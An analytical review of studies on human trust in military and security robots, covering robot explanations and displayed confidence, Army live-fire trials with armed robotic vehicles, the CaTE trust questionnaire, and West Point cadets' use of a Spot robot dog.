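Lin and colleagues explain this by saying that people can think of a robot as an advanced tool or as a teammate. Reading an X-ray is a job for a tool, but judging whether a man is angry enough to attack is something a human partner would do, so a student's opinion of robots as partners becomes relevant.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Confidence in robots that read *physical* sensors should have predicted trust in the sensor-reading robot, but it too predicted trust mainly in the motive-reading one (0.45 against 0.11). A simpler possibility is that people fall back on their existing opinion of robots when they can't judge the evidence. They may find a weapon's shape easy to interpret but have little idea how well a warm face reveals hostile intent.

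The researchers suggest choosing operators with moderate attitudes to robots, to filter out people who trust them too much or too little. That seems premature, because the simulation set no standard for how accurate the robot was, so we can't tell whether the moderate students trusted it more appropriately than the rest.

### Declared good intentions

Lyons and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's stated social intent in *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021). They showed 320 people a video similar to the checkpoint video. The robot had one of two levels of reliability and one of four stated intents, which made eight groups of about 40 people.

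Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, while stated intent affected only perceived trustworthiness. But with about 80 people per statement, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), a follow-up with 340 people from Mechanical Turk, did find one. People trusted a security robot more when its description gave it benevolent rather than self-protective intentions. The description seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over whether to act on its intentions.

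Trusting a robot because it states good intentions is dangerous, since a manufacturer can load the same sentence about protecting visitors onto a robot that rarely misreads a badge and onto one that often does. The sentence therefore gives a visitor no evidence about which robot is at the gate. If it makes people trust the unreliable robot more, they will be slower to step in when that robot threatens the wrong man. The danger is greater when a robot has discretion over the use of force, because its behavior is harder to predict and people need better evidence about it.

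*Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* suggests that making a robot's intent-based programming available could increase public acceptance. That would be reasonable if the intention were a rule that outsiders could test, unlike "I care about your safety". For example, if the rule were that the robot never fires at somebody who is walking away, an inspector could walk away from it a few hundred times and count how often it fired.

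### Explanations after a failure or a surprise

An explanation of a particular event is more informative than a general declaration, but people don't always draw the right conclusion from it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on two simulated military patrols. The Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the study, and one of the researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. A partner with a bomb detector led the way, either a four-legged robot (for half of the students) or a human soldier. Someone in the next room controlled both partners. Students with the human partner met this person beforehand, while the experimenters led the others to believe that the robot was autonomous.

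On each patrol, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. On one patrol, the partner then blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the partner three times on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
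| **Error:** benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| **Error:** integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Choice:** benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Choice:** integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings did not differ significantly between the robot and the human. The drop in benevolence ratings after the second explanation makes sense, since the students had just learned that their partner would risk their lives to save time. The rise in ability ratings after the first explanation is odd, because the robot's sensor would be just as weak around the next bend. Some students apparently blamed the sensor as if it were separate from the robot. Every group received an explanation, so part of the recovery may also have come from walking on for a while without another explosion.

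These results give a designer who wants to maximize trust a reason to have the robot blame its sensor even when it took a deliberate risk. The soldier would then like the robot more but be less able to predict what it will do next.

In an earlier experiment, *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants followed a robot dog to a supply drop. The robot left the agreed route, silently for half of the participants. It gave the others regular updates and explained that the river had dried up, which opened a faster way. Right after the detour, participants who heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who did not.

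Participants then learned either that the team had arrived early or that the riverbed had turned out to be quicksand and the mission had failed. Success added 1.6 points, about twice the 0.8 added by the explanation. But the benefit of explaining was not significantly smaller when the mission failed, even though the robot's stated reason had proved partly wrong.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, found that explanations protected trust less well. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them straight away. Trust fell about as far whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better when the robot had explained. Together, these experiments qualify the Army's older result. Explanations can greatly help trust when a robot does something unexpected that may be right, but they also make people react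 less strongly to a plain mistake, which is not always desirable.

### Displayed confidence and the use of advice

A robot can also state how sure it is. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested the effect of this on 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel, who watched videos of two house searches guided by a drone. In each house the drone gave one correct warning and later missed a danger. Only one of the two drones gave a certainty figure with its advice, such as "70% certainty".

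Both groups trusted the drone slightly more when it displayed the figures (3.62 against 3.36 out of 6 for civilians, 3.54 against 3.35 for military personnel), though it performed no better. Among civilians, trust also fell less after the mistake when the figures were shown. This is reasonable if the figures are accurate, since a 70% all-clear should be wrong three times in ten. But if a drone displayed 70% and was right only half the time, people would trust it more after a mistake than its accuracy justified.

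An apology helped civilians' trust recover but had no significant effect on the military group's trust. In a debriefing, some of the military participants said they would say "I was wrong" but seldom "I am sorry". The two groups may not differ, because an effect can be significant in one sample of 65 and not in another by chance.

Higher trust ratings don't show that people use advice better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants used automated advice to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a task. They used the advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but information about the system's confidence did not help. (The journal published a *Correction* (2025) to the paper.) *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from confidence estimates when people worked on collision problems. Their trust in the aid was only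 weakly related to whether they followed it.

Transparency can therefore help people rely on a machine correctly, but the benefit depends on what the machine shows and who is using it. One relevant trait may be how well operators control their attention, according to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025). Letting operators set the level of transparency themselves doesn't seem to help, since Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could do so were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

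Greater transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the machine, and an overall accuracy score can hide this. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 64 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions (64 acceptances and 14 rejections). With explanations, the operator accepts 76 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions. The explanations improve overall accuracy, but the operator also follows two more wrong recommendations, and in targeting software each of those could kill someone.

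*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues for moving from repairing trust to "satisficing" it, or aiming for a level that is good enough. To reach that level, soldiers probably need to learn where a robot fails before they set out with it. A soldier who knows that a drone misses bombs in wet ground can check the wet ground even when the drone's display shows high confidence.

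## Soldiers operating armed robots in live exercises

In the summer of 2020, twelve cavalry soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, spent about a month training on armed robots, firing live ammunition from them, and finding out where they failed. These soldiers had to control real weapons and deal with real faults, whereas cadets have trained with unarmed robot dogs and service members have answered surveys about hypothetical machines. But such exercises involve very few people and no comparison group, and nobody controls which parts break.

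### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The robots were four M113 armoured personnel carriers fitted with machine guns, sensors and software for driving without a person at the controls. Each had an operator to drive it and a gunner, who both sat in the back of one of two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Four more soldiers crewed the Bradleys. According to DVIDS's *Fort Carson Soldiers Complete Phase I of Next Generation Combat Vehicle Testing*, the soldiers had two weeks to learn the systems before a week of live fire.

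The crews could shoot well with the robots. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports four crews' scores on seven engagements each, with up to 100 points per engagement and 70 needed to qualify. The crews qualified on 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time and scored 689 and 685 out of 700. (The published total for the first is 684, but its seven scores add up to 689, which also matches the published average.) A third crew scored zero on its first engagement and 100 on the other six. The least experienced crew scored only 299 because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

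The same soldiers had a low opinion of the robots. They rated their agreement with four statements about the vehicles from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), and the average for every statement was below the midpoint of 4.

| The robotic vehicle's... | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safety | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

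These averages appear to be based on only seven answers from operators and six from gunners, because the operators' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and the gunners' are all multiples of one-sixth. There were only four robots, so some soldiers probably answered more than once. If the operators did give seven whole-number answers on autonomous capability, six must have been 1 and the other 4 to produce the reported average and standard deviation, so the operators' answers about the self-driving were nearly unanimous.

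The gunners also gave the self-driving a low rating, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, some gunners were repeating what they heard from the operator in the next seat, and the thirteen answers are even weaker evidence than they seem.

Soldiers also rated their trust in the systems that showed them their surroundings, such as the 360-degree cameras, from 0 (no trust) to 100 (high trust). Robot operators averaged 26, while the averages for the other three roles ranged from 43 to 52. The standard deviations were all above 30, so soldiers in the same role disagreed widely.

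Their behaviour roughly matched their answers. Brewer and colleagues report that the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training. The researchers don't report which tasks these were, or how often a crew switched off an automatic function.

### Under-trust or sound judgment

Doing a job by hand is under-reliance only if the machine would have done it better, and the evidence suggests that soldiers were right to drive the robots themselves. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) quotes an engineering director who said that the sensors couldn't distinguish a small puddle from one eight feet deep, so a robot driving itself might get stuck. A sergeant wanted a better view down steep slopes, because the vehicles could overturn. The robots also had a speed limit in autonomous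 mode, for safety, so letting them drive themselves might have taken longer.

Automatic target recognition worked while the vehicle was stationary, Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, but the Army still had to work out how to use it on the move and pass the results to the gunner. Brigadier General Coffman, who was in charge, told Shephard in *Recent trials help RCV thinking to evolve* that teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles would make units more effective once certain technologies matured.

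One sergeant welcomed the map display, calling it "a godsend" to be able to track his own position at all times. Soldiers who liked the map but disliked the self-driving were judging each feature separately, as calibration requires.

There is some evidence for under-trust. Coffman called the system's ability to spot enemies "exceptional", yet soldiers gave the camera systems middling or poor ratings. A general who runs a programme has reasons to praise it, and the soldiers had to put up with faulty displays and what another sergeant called the "frenetic pace" of working with the cameras. But the least experienced crew lost points because it found targets slowly, so target recognition might have helped it. Recognition worked when the robot stood still, which it could presumably have done for much of the shooting, since six of the seven engagements were defensive. The best two crews had almost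 nothing to gain because they were already within 15 points of a perfect score.

On balance, the soldiers' caution seems reasonable given how immature the equipment was, certainly for driving. To confirm this, the Army would need a log of what happened in each driving mode. If, for example, robots got stuck on one stretch in ten when driving themselves and one in fifty when driven by hand, the operators were right to be cautious. If the rates were reversed, they were wasting effort and putting the vehicle at risk.

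Soldiers can stay wary of a function after its faults are fixed, though, because they won't notice the improvement if they have switched it off. Those who trust a bad function too much will probably find out when it fails. Repeated trials are therefore useful. If soldiers rate each improved version on the same questions, researchers can see whether trust rises as the faults disappear. The Army planned to collect both soldiers' feedback and performance data at a larger follow-up at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, according to the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*.

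### What the crews said to each other

Brewer and colleagues also ran transcripts of the crews' speech from four gunnery runs through software that counts words by category. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", generally made up 6% to 8% of what the crews said, compared with about 2.7% in ordinary speech and writing. In the lowest-scoring run, they made up about 4%. The researchers suggest that counting such words could show how well a team is working and might improve on existing measures of trust.

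Four runs are weak evidence for that. A crew that can't find its targets has less to describe, so the missing words could result from poor shooting rather than poor teamwork. The link between speech and trust is weaker still. One gunner might say "look" constantly because the crew works well together, and another because he doesn't believe what the camera shows him. Researchers would have to compare word counts with what crews let the robot do before they could use speech to measure trust in it.

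### Crews who distrusted a robot and wanted more automation

An earlier exercise makes it less likely that soldiers simply dislike automation. In October 2018, four soldiers and four Marines spent a week at Fort Benning, Georgia, as the first troops to operate the Robotic Wingman, a Humvee with a remotely controlled weapon. Each crew rode in a second Humvee driven by an engineer. The vehicle commander authorised each engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger.

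Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, list 32 problems from that week, of which 24 were technical errors. The weapon misfired several times. During one live run it jumped upwards on the gunner's screen three times in the middle of a trigger pull, and it fired at too high an angle, which led to a ceasefire. In another run it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Crew members said they felt unsafe with the weapon and that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust. Given these faults, their distrust seems justified and not a case of under-trust.

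Operator error and design choices also caused problems. One operator reversed the robot at full sensitivity and nearly hit a safety vehicle. Some of the weapon's jumping was intentional. If a gunner disarmed the weapon and then pressed the palm switch to move it, the weapon rose into a "surveillance" position while the camera's elevation stayed the same. Unless someone had explained this, the movement would be as unpredictable to the gunner as a malfunction. The designers hadn't expected gunners to disarm between targets, which is standard practice for soldiers.

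Scores improved with practice. The Army crew scored 306 out of 700 in its first live run and 563 two days later, while the Marines improved from 178 to 327. The engineers knew the system far better than anyone else, but they scored 556 in their own live demonstration, no better than the Army crew's second run. Conditions differed, because the troops had to fire with the robot's wheels blocked, but the comparison suggests that the equipment limited the crews' scores more than their attitudes did.

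Both crews nevertheless asked for more automation, which suggests they did not reject machines on principle. In simulator training, they had used software that swung the weapon towards a target another crew member had marked, and found it extremely helpful. They wanted it on the real vehicle, where they had to aim by hand with an over-sensitive joystick.

But the engineers had left that function off because an elevation problem made it point inaccurately on the real vehicle. The crews had learned to trust it in a simulator, where it generally worked, so they would have trusted it too much on the range. Two participants seemed aware of the general danger and asked for more varied training, since practising one scenario too often can make people overconfident. Participants also wanted to rehearse faults such as a lost connection.

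Training in a simulator can therefore teach soldiers the controls but also lead them to expect a better robot than the one they will get. The same caution applies to a later Wingman experiment in which, according to the U.S. Army, crew members and artificial agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion", because the crews were West Point cadets working in a simulator, with an Army researcher as their commander.

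### The Army's attempt to measure trust in armed robots

In 2023, the US Defense Department and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find ways to show that military AI deserves trust and that its users trust it appropriately. The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust.

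An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey did the part of the work on armed robots. It collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*).

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with armed quadrupeds and lethal drones expected by 2030 and 2040 |
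| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone and watched live drops |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and a simulated armed quadruped |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Used new systems against an opposing force, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 used a drone that dropped training rounds, and 6 trained with an armed quadruped |

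The total of 114 is large for this field, but only the 24 soldiers in the last row could fire or drop anything from a physical robot themselves. The rest can still provide useful evidence. For example, eleven soldiers in the force-on-force exercises answered trust questionnaires before and after training on a lethal drone and again after platoon and company missions, so researchers could track how their trust changed.

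The laboratory put the 18 drone users in the live-fire event into three groups, for which the drone worked with different degrees of success. Comparing the groups could have shown whether soldiers calibrate their trust, trusting the drone more when it works better, but the event ended when all three drones had broken.

The quadruped did little better. Six soldiers were meant to fire its weapon at fixed targets, but the robot malfunctioned, and only four managed to zero the weapon (adjust its sights so that shots land where the gunner aims) and complete a round of practice.

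Mezzacappa and colleagues call the loss of the drones an important data point on soldiers' trust, but they don't publish anyone's trust scores. They also don't say how many drops the drones made before they broke, which matters because drones that fail after three drops deserve much less trust than drones that last for three hundred.

Trust also depends on the kind of failure. If a drone crashes before reaching the enemy, the squad loses only the drone, but if it drops its munition on the squad, it kills people. A soldier could reasonably expect a drone to crash often and still be willing to stand near it.

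### Why the questionnaire did not clearly measure trust

The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because the existing ones came mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. With advice from a major and a sergeant first class, the researchers asked soldiers to compare the robot with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, covering a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Some questions used a 1-to-5 scale, and others were true-or-false or short-answer.

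These questions are much more relevant to an infantryman than whether he finds automation dependable in general. But a problem appeared when the researchers ran a factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If soldiers who think a robot will stick to the plan also tend to think it will hit its target, one underlying opinion, or factor, may explain both answers.

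The analysis produced four factors. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, one whether it was negligent or dangerous, and one how it compared with a soldier. The fourth had positively worded questions about trust, but their loadings were negative, so agreeing with them went with a lower score on the factor.

A trust scale can reasonably have several factors, since trustworthiness may well have parts, as in the model of ability, benevolence and integrity. But a single total then hides differences that a commander needs to know about. One soldier might think that a quadruped follows the plan well but is liable to shoot someone on its own side, while another might think that it is harmless but useless. Both could get the same total, though the first needs to hear about safety and the second about what the robot can do.

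The fourth factor is more worrying because questions that ask directly about trust should be the easiest to interpret, yet Mezzacappa and colleagues could only call the result odd. They concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. The minus sign itself could be trivial, because a statistician can reverse the direction of a whole factor.

They partly blame a few questions that were confusing or double-barrelled (asking about two things at once). An invented example of a double-barrelled question is "I trust the drone to find the enemy and avoid my own squad." A soldier who trusts it to do only the first can't express his view in one rating. He might choose 3, which looks like mild uncertainty, or answer only the half that worries him. If soldiers handle the question in different ways, their answers to it become less consistent with their answers to the rest of the questionnaire.

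The small, varied sample probably weakened the analysis, which combined answers from 67 soldiers across the force-on-force exercises, the engineering event and the virtual environment. These soldiers had used different machines, including a quadruped, a lethal drone and planning software. Questions may have grouped together because of how the machines differed rather than how soldiers think about trust. The researchers sensibly plan to use the results of this first attempt to improve the questionnaire.

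### What it would take to certify calibrated trust

Even a perfect questionnaire could not show that soldiers' trust in a robot is calibrated, because it would measure only their trust. Researchers would also need the robot's failure rate in the conditions where soldiers will use it, and a way to compare that rate with a rating on a five-point scale.

Certifying what trained crews do would be more practical. Testers would count how often crews overrule the robot when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, but this takes a lot of testing. Suppose the Army wants 95% confidence that crews catch at least 90% of a robot's mistakes. Even if crews catch every mistake in the test, it must include at least 29. With only 28, crews that catch exactly 90% would still have a perfect record slightly more than 5% of the time (0.9²⁸ = 0.052). If the robot makes a mistake once in 20 engagements,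 29 mistakes take about 580 engagements, more than three fragile drones would survive. Testers could stage mistakes or use a simulator, but they would have to show that soldiers react the same way to real mistakes.

The result would also apply only to the version of the robot tested, in similar conditions and with similarly trained crews. A software update could make the certificate wrong by changing how reliable the robot is while soldiers' trust stayed the same. So a manufacturer can't honestly sell "calibrated trust" as a feature of the robot.

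Official interest in calibrated trust has grown faster than the evidence. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for people who test military AI, lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing will be critical. CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons in April 2025. That year, Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and analysing their soldier data and relying on future funding to interpret it fully.

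In March 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for a general way to test people and AI together. It asked companies for a system that would compare people alone, AI alone and the two as a team, including under simulated operational stress (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). This comparison would have helped at Fort Carson, where nobody published figures on how well the robots performed without the soldiers' manual work.

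The Army changed its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in May 2025 because of complexity and rising costs, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, and by August it wanted a commercial vehicle for no more than $650,000 each. The converted M113s at Fort Carson were stand-ins for a future robot, so soldiers who get the cheaper vehicle will have to learn its limits for themselves, including how deep a puddle it can cross.

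## West Point cadets and a robot dog in field training

In a field study at the US Military Academy at West Point, researchers gave platoons of cadets Spot, an unarmed, bright yellow robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. The cadets were free to ignore it, whereas the soldiers at Fort Carson had to work with whatever robots the Army gave them. Some platoons came to depend on Spot and others left it behind, so the study shows what cadets did with the robot as well as what they thought of it. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira's article about the study, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, is mostly a story with quotations and few numbers.

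The 357 cadets were on a summer leadership course. Nearly all were aged 19 to 21, and 73% were male. Close to a hundred were women, but the article doesn't compare their trust in Spot with the men's. About three in four cadets had never used a robot in military training, and fewer than 1% had "a lot" of experience with one. Most thought they could complete a task with a robot, but they tended to see robots as tools rather than teammates.

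The researchers had only a couple of minutes to explain Spot's features, and they avoided telling the cadets whether or how to use it. Cadets could give it orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree. A researcher then steered Spot so that it seemed to obey by itself, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. Spot can find its own way between set points, but the researchers chose to steer it because the cadets' training was graded and they wanted the robot to behave reliably.

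### A raid and an attack

On the raid, cadets had to quickly attack a group of buildings. At first they rolled their eyes at Spot, and one platoon leader asked sarcastically what it could do. Some platoons never used it, and others kept it as a backup. But many eventually sent it ahead to look for the enemy with its 360-degree camera while they stayed out of danger. They then had it enter first, climb the stairs and check upper rooms for fighters and weapons. By the end, cadets were discussing how they would use it in a real war.

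On the attack, cadets had to push through thick woodland towards an enemy vehicle. Some were keen at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. On the march they found it loud enough to warn the enemy, slower than they were, and as hesitant on rough ground as "a skittish dog", so they abandoned it.

The mission probably explains most of this difference, since nearly all the complaints were about the march. Cadets on the raid also noticed that Spot was noisy and bright yellow, but it was already near the buildings when they arrived, so its noise and pace mattered less.

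Expectations may also explain some of the difference, because the cadets on the raid expected little and some of those on the attack expected a lot. A robot that reminds people of the Terminator raises high expectations. *beyond the code*, a 2025 magazine article from the Buccino Leadership Institute about military robot teams, warns that soldiers may discard a robot that looks more sophisticated than it turns out to be.

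### How trust formed and how it collapsed

Cadets on the raid could find out whether Spot was useful by sending it to scout the buildings. If it did badly, they lost only a few minutes and could still send people. Even so, most didn't trust Spot enough to use it until near the end. On the attack, a platoon couldn't test Spot on the march without slowing itself down.

The short introduction can't have helped. *Cadets Conduct CLDT Converging AI with Small Unit Tactics* (Garcia, 2023) describes the same summer course with a drone and a wheeled robot called the Dozer. The cadets got at most about five minutes of introduction, and one said afterwards that they couldn't use the Dozer to its potential without training.

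Military participants in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), which included a virtual mission with a robot, said that trust "comes on foot but goes on horseback". This pattern may be quite rational. Spot's noise and pace hardly vary, so a cadet can learn about them by walking beside it for ten minutes. Its skill at finding enemies is a success rate, which takes many trials to learn. Under the formula used above for the simulated squad robot, an observer who starts with no idea of Spot's skill should estimate it at 80% after three finds in three attempts, and would need to see 18 finds in a row to reach 95%.

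People also seem to react more to failures they can see. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants a video of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before and after the video, each person bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

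| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle around without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

None of these robots put the bottle in the trash, but people marked down the clumsy ones most. In the last case, 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the five failures differ in their effect is fairly weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests), and only $2 was at stake. If the pattern holds for scouting robots, though, soldiers could overlook dangerous failures. Cadets noticed Spot's clumsy faults on the march at once. On the raid, the robot could climb the stairs smoothly, sweep the room with its camera and miss a man behind the door, and soldiers might believe the room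 was clear until one of them walked in.

Trust can also recover. Participants in the betting experiment then watched two videos of the arm doing the job properly, and by the end they saw it as reliable again, regardless of which failure they had seen. Cadets who left Spot in the woods did not get to see it perform better afterward.

Apologies seem to help less than good performance does. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people do construction-style tasks with a four-legged robot that looked sad and apologised after failing. Participants' trust ratings recovered 44% of the loss when the robot delivered materials and 38% when it gathered information. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This seems plausible,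 since an apology doesn't fix the fault.

### Trust in a task or in a machine

A cadet could reasonably trust Spot to search a building but not to keep up on a march. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested how far trust carries over from one task to another. They recruited 32 participants on a university campus and had them watch a household robot either succeed or fail at two similar tasks. Both tasks involved either picking up and placing objects or finding its way around a room. Participants then rated their trust in the robot to do these and other tasks from 1 to 7.

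Trust in a new task differed from trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points when the new task was of the same kind and 1.78 points when it was of the other kind. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about overall trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks much like the ones they had watched, but at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other kind. Squaring these correlations shows that overall trust accounted for about 87% of the variation in the first case and 25% to 36% in the second.

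When participants saw a simulated self-driving car succeed, their trust also carried over better to easier manoeuvres (an average difference of 1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43). The printed household averages are reversed, but the accompanying text describes the same pattern, so this looks like a mistake. Cadets who had watched Spot climb a staircase might therefore trust it on a flat floor but not in a thicket.

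Soh and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, though 32 people are far too few to rule one out. People with more experience of robots tended to trust the robots in the study more at first, which may partly explain why the cadets were slow to start trusting the robot dog.

These were ratings, but decisions follow a similar pattern. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people from Mechanical Turk played a game with a simulated drone. They could let the drone choose where to go, or give up points to take control. They first used it to search for targets, then decided whether to rely on it for mapping and firefighting. Their overall trust in the drone wasn't enough to predict these decisions, which also depended on what they thought it could do and what they thought it was trying to achieve.

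The cadet study fits the idea that trust depends on the task rather than the robot, but can't confirm it, because the article describes different cadets on the two missions. A better test would give each platoon both missions in random order. If trust depends on the task, a platoon that has just left Spot behind on a march should still be willing to send it into a building the next day, whereas it would refuse if trust depended on the robot.

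Relying on a machine in conditions that don't suit it can have serious consequences. Michael Novitsky, an assistant professor at West Point, told Garcia about an exercise at Quantico, Virginia, in which his side had put its effort into drones and "got demolished" when the wind rose and the drones couldn't fly.

### Trust in the person steering

Soldiers who work near a robot often depend on a comrade who controls it, so they have to judge both the operator and the machine. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), a paper from a larger study of Spot in military training, found that team members who trusted Spot's operator more also trusted and relied on the robot more, and were more willing to use it in future exercises.

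The paper suggests that increasing trust in the operator may be a good way to increase confidence in the robot. But the finding is a correlation with several possible explanations. A skilled operator makes a robot perform better, so it can be reasonable to trust both. Some people are also more trusting in general and rate both the operator and the robot highly.

Even if trust in the operator causes trust in the robot, increasing trust in the operator could be a mistake. Suppose an operator points the robot's camera at the right spot 95% of the time, and the camera then reveals 70% of tripwires. Together they find about 67% (0.95 × 0.70). If the platoon expects them to find 90% because the operator is popular, soldiers will walk into tripwires they could have looked for themselves.

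It's also unclear how much trusting an operator changes what people do. Xie and colleagues told some players that another person was steering the drone and others that a robot was, though the same software steered it in both cases. Players reported more trust when they believed a person was steering, but they didn't always hand over control more often.

The operator study also raises a doubt about the Wizard of Oz method at West Point, because cadets could hardly rate their trust in an operator without knowing that Spot had one. According to the Modern War Institute article, cadets perceived Spot as autonomous. If some of them knew that a person was steering it, their trust in Spot was partly trust in the operator.

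### Whether the cadets were right to rely on Spot

Even cadets who believed Spot was autonomous were relying on a person's judgment. When a cadet asked to see the other side of a Humvee, a human understood the request and worked out where to send the robot. A truly autonomous Spot might have gone to the wrong vehicle. But the noise, and to some extent the pace, came from the machine itself. The study is therefore better evidence about why cadets reject a robot like Spot than about whether they would accept one that had to understand orders by itself.

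One of Spot's successes is also ambiguous. A cadet recalled that it "passed through an area that had a trip mine set", which prevented a casualty. It sounds as though Spot walked into the mine rather than detected it. Sending a robot first is still a good idea if it sets off mines before people reach them, but a cadet who concluded from this that Spot could find mines would be mistaken.

The article doesn't report how many enemies Spot missed, or whether platoons that used it did better than platoons that didn't. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the cadets on the raid trusted it too much. Suppose that each room in a ten-room building has a 20% chance of containing a fighter, and that the robot never raises a false alarm. If it finds 90% of fighters and reports that the building is clear, there is still a 22% chance that at least one remains. If it finds only half of them, the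 chance is 69%. The robot would send the cadets the same reassuring pictures in both cases.

Because using Spot was optional, comparison is even harder. Platoons that used it may have been bolder or better led, so they might have done well without it. Each platoon, rather than each cadet, probably made the choice, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of cadets. If a platoon has about 35 members, the 357 cadets represent only about ten separate decisions.

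Researchers could keep the free choice and still test whether reliance was warranted. They would hide a known number of fighters in the buildings, have the operator follow a script in which Spot misses some of them, and count how often cadets enter a room without checking it because Spot has reported it clear. They would also randomly assign some platoons to do the same raid without a robot, since ten exhausted cadets searching a building will miss people too.

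## Robots that advise on whether to kill

Cadets who saw Spot struggle on the march left it behind, but people in an earlier experiment kept following a robot that had failed. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a guide robot to a room and then staged a fire. All 26 went where the robot directed them, although half had seen it guide them badly minutes earlier.

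Most of the volunteers in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) were college students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, it led people into the wrong room and circled twice before taking them to the right one. While the volunteers took a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had entered through.

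Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests in which the robot failed in other ways. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 people in all the tests, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since the original 26 all followed it, 11 of these 16 must have too. In one test the robot pointed to a dark room, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

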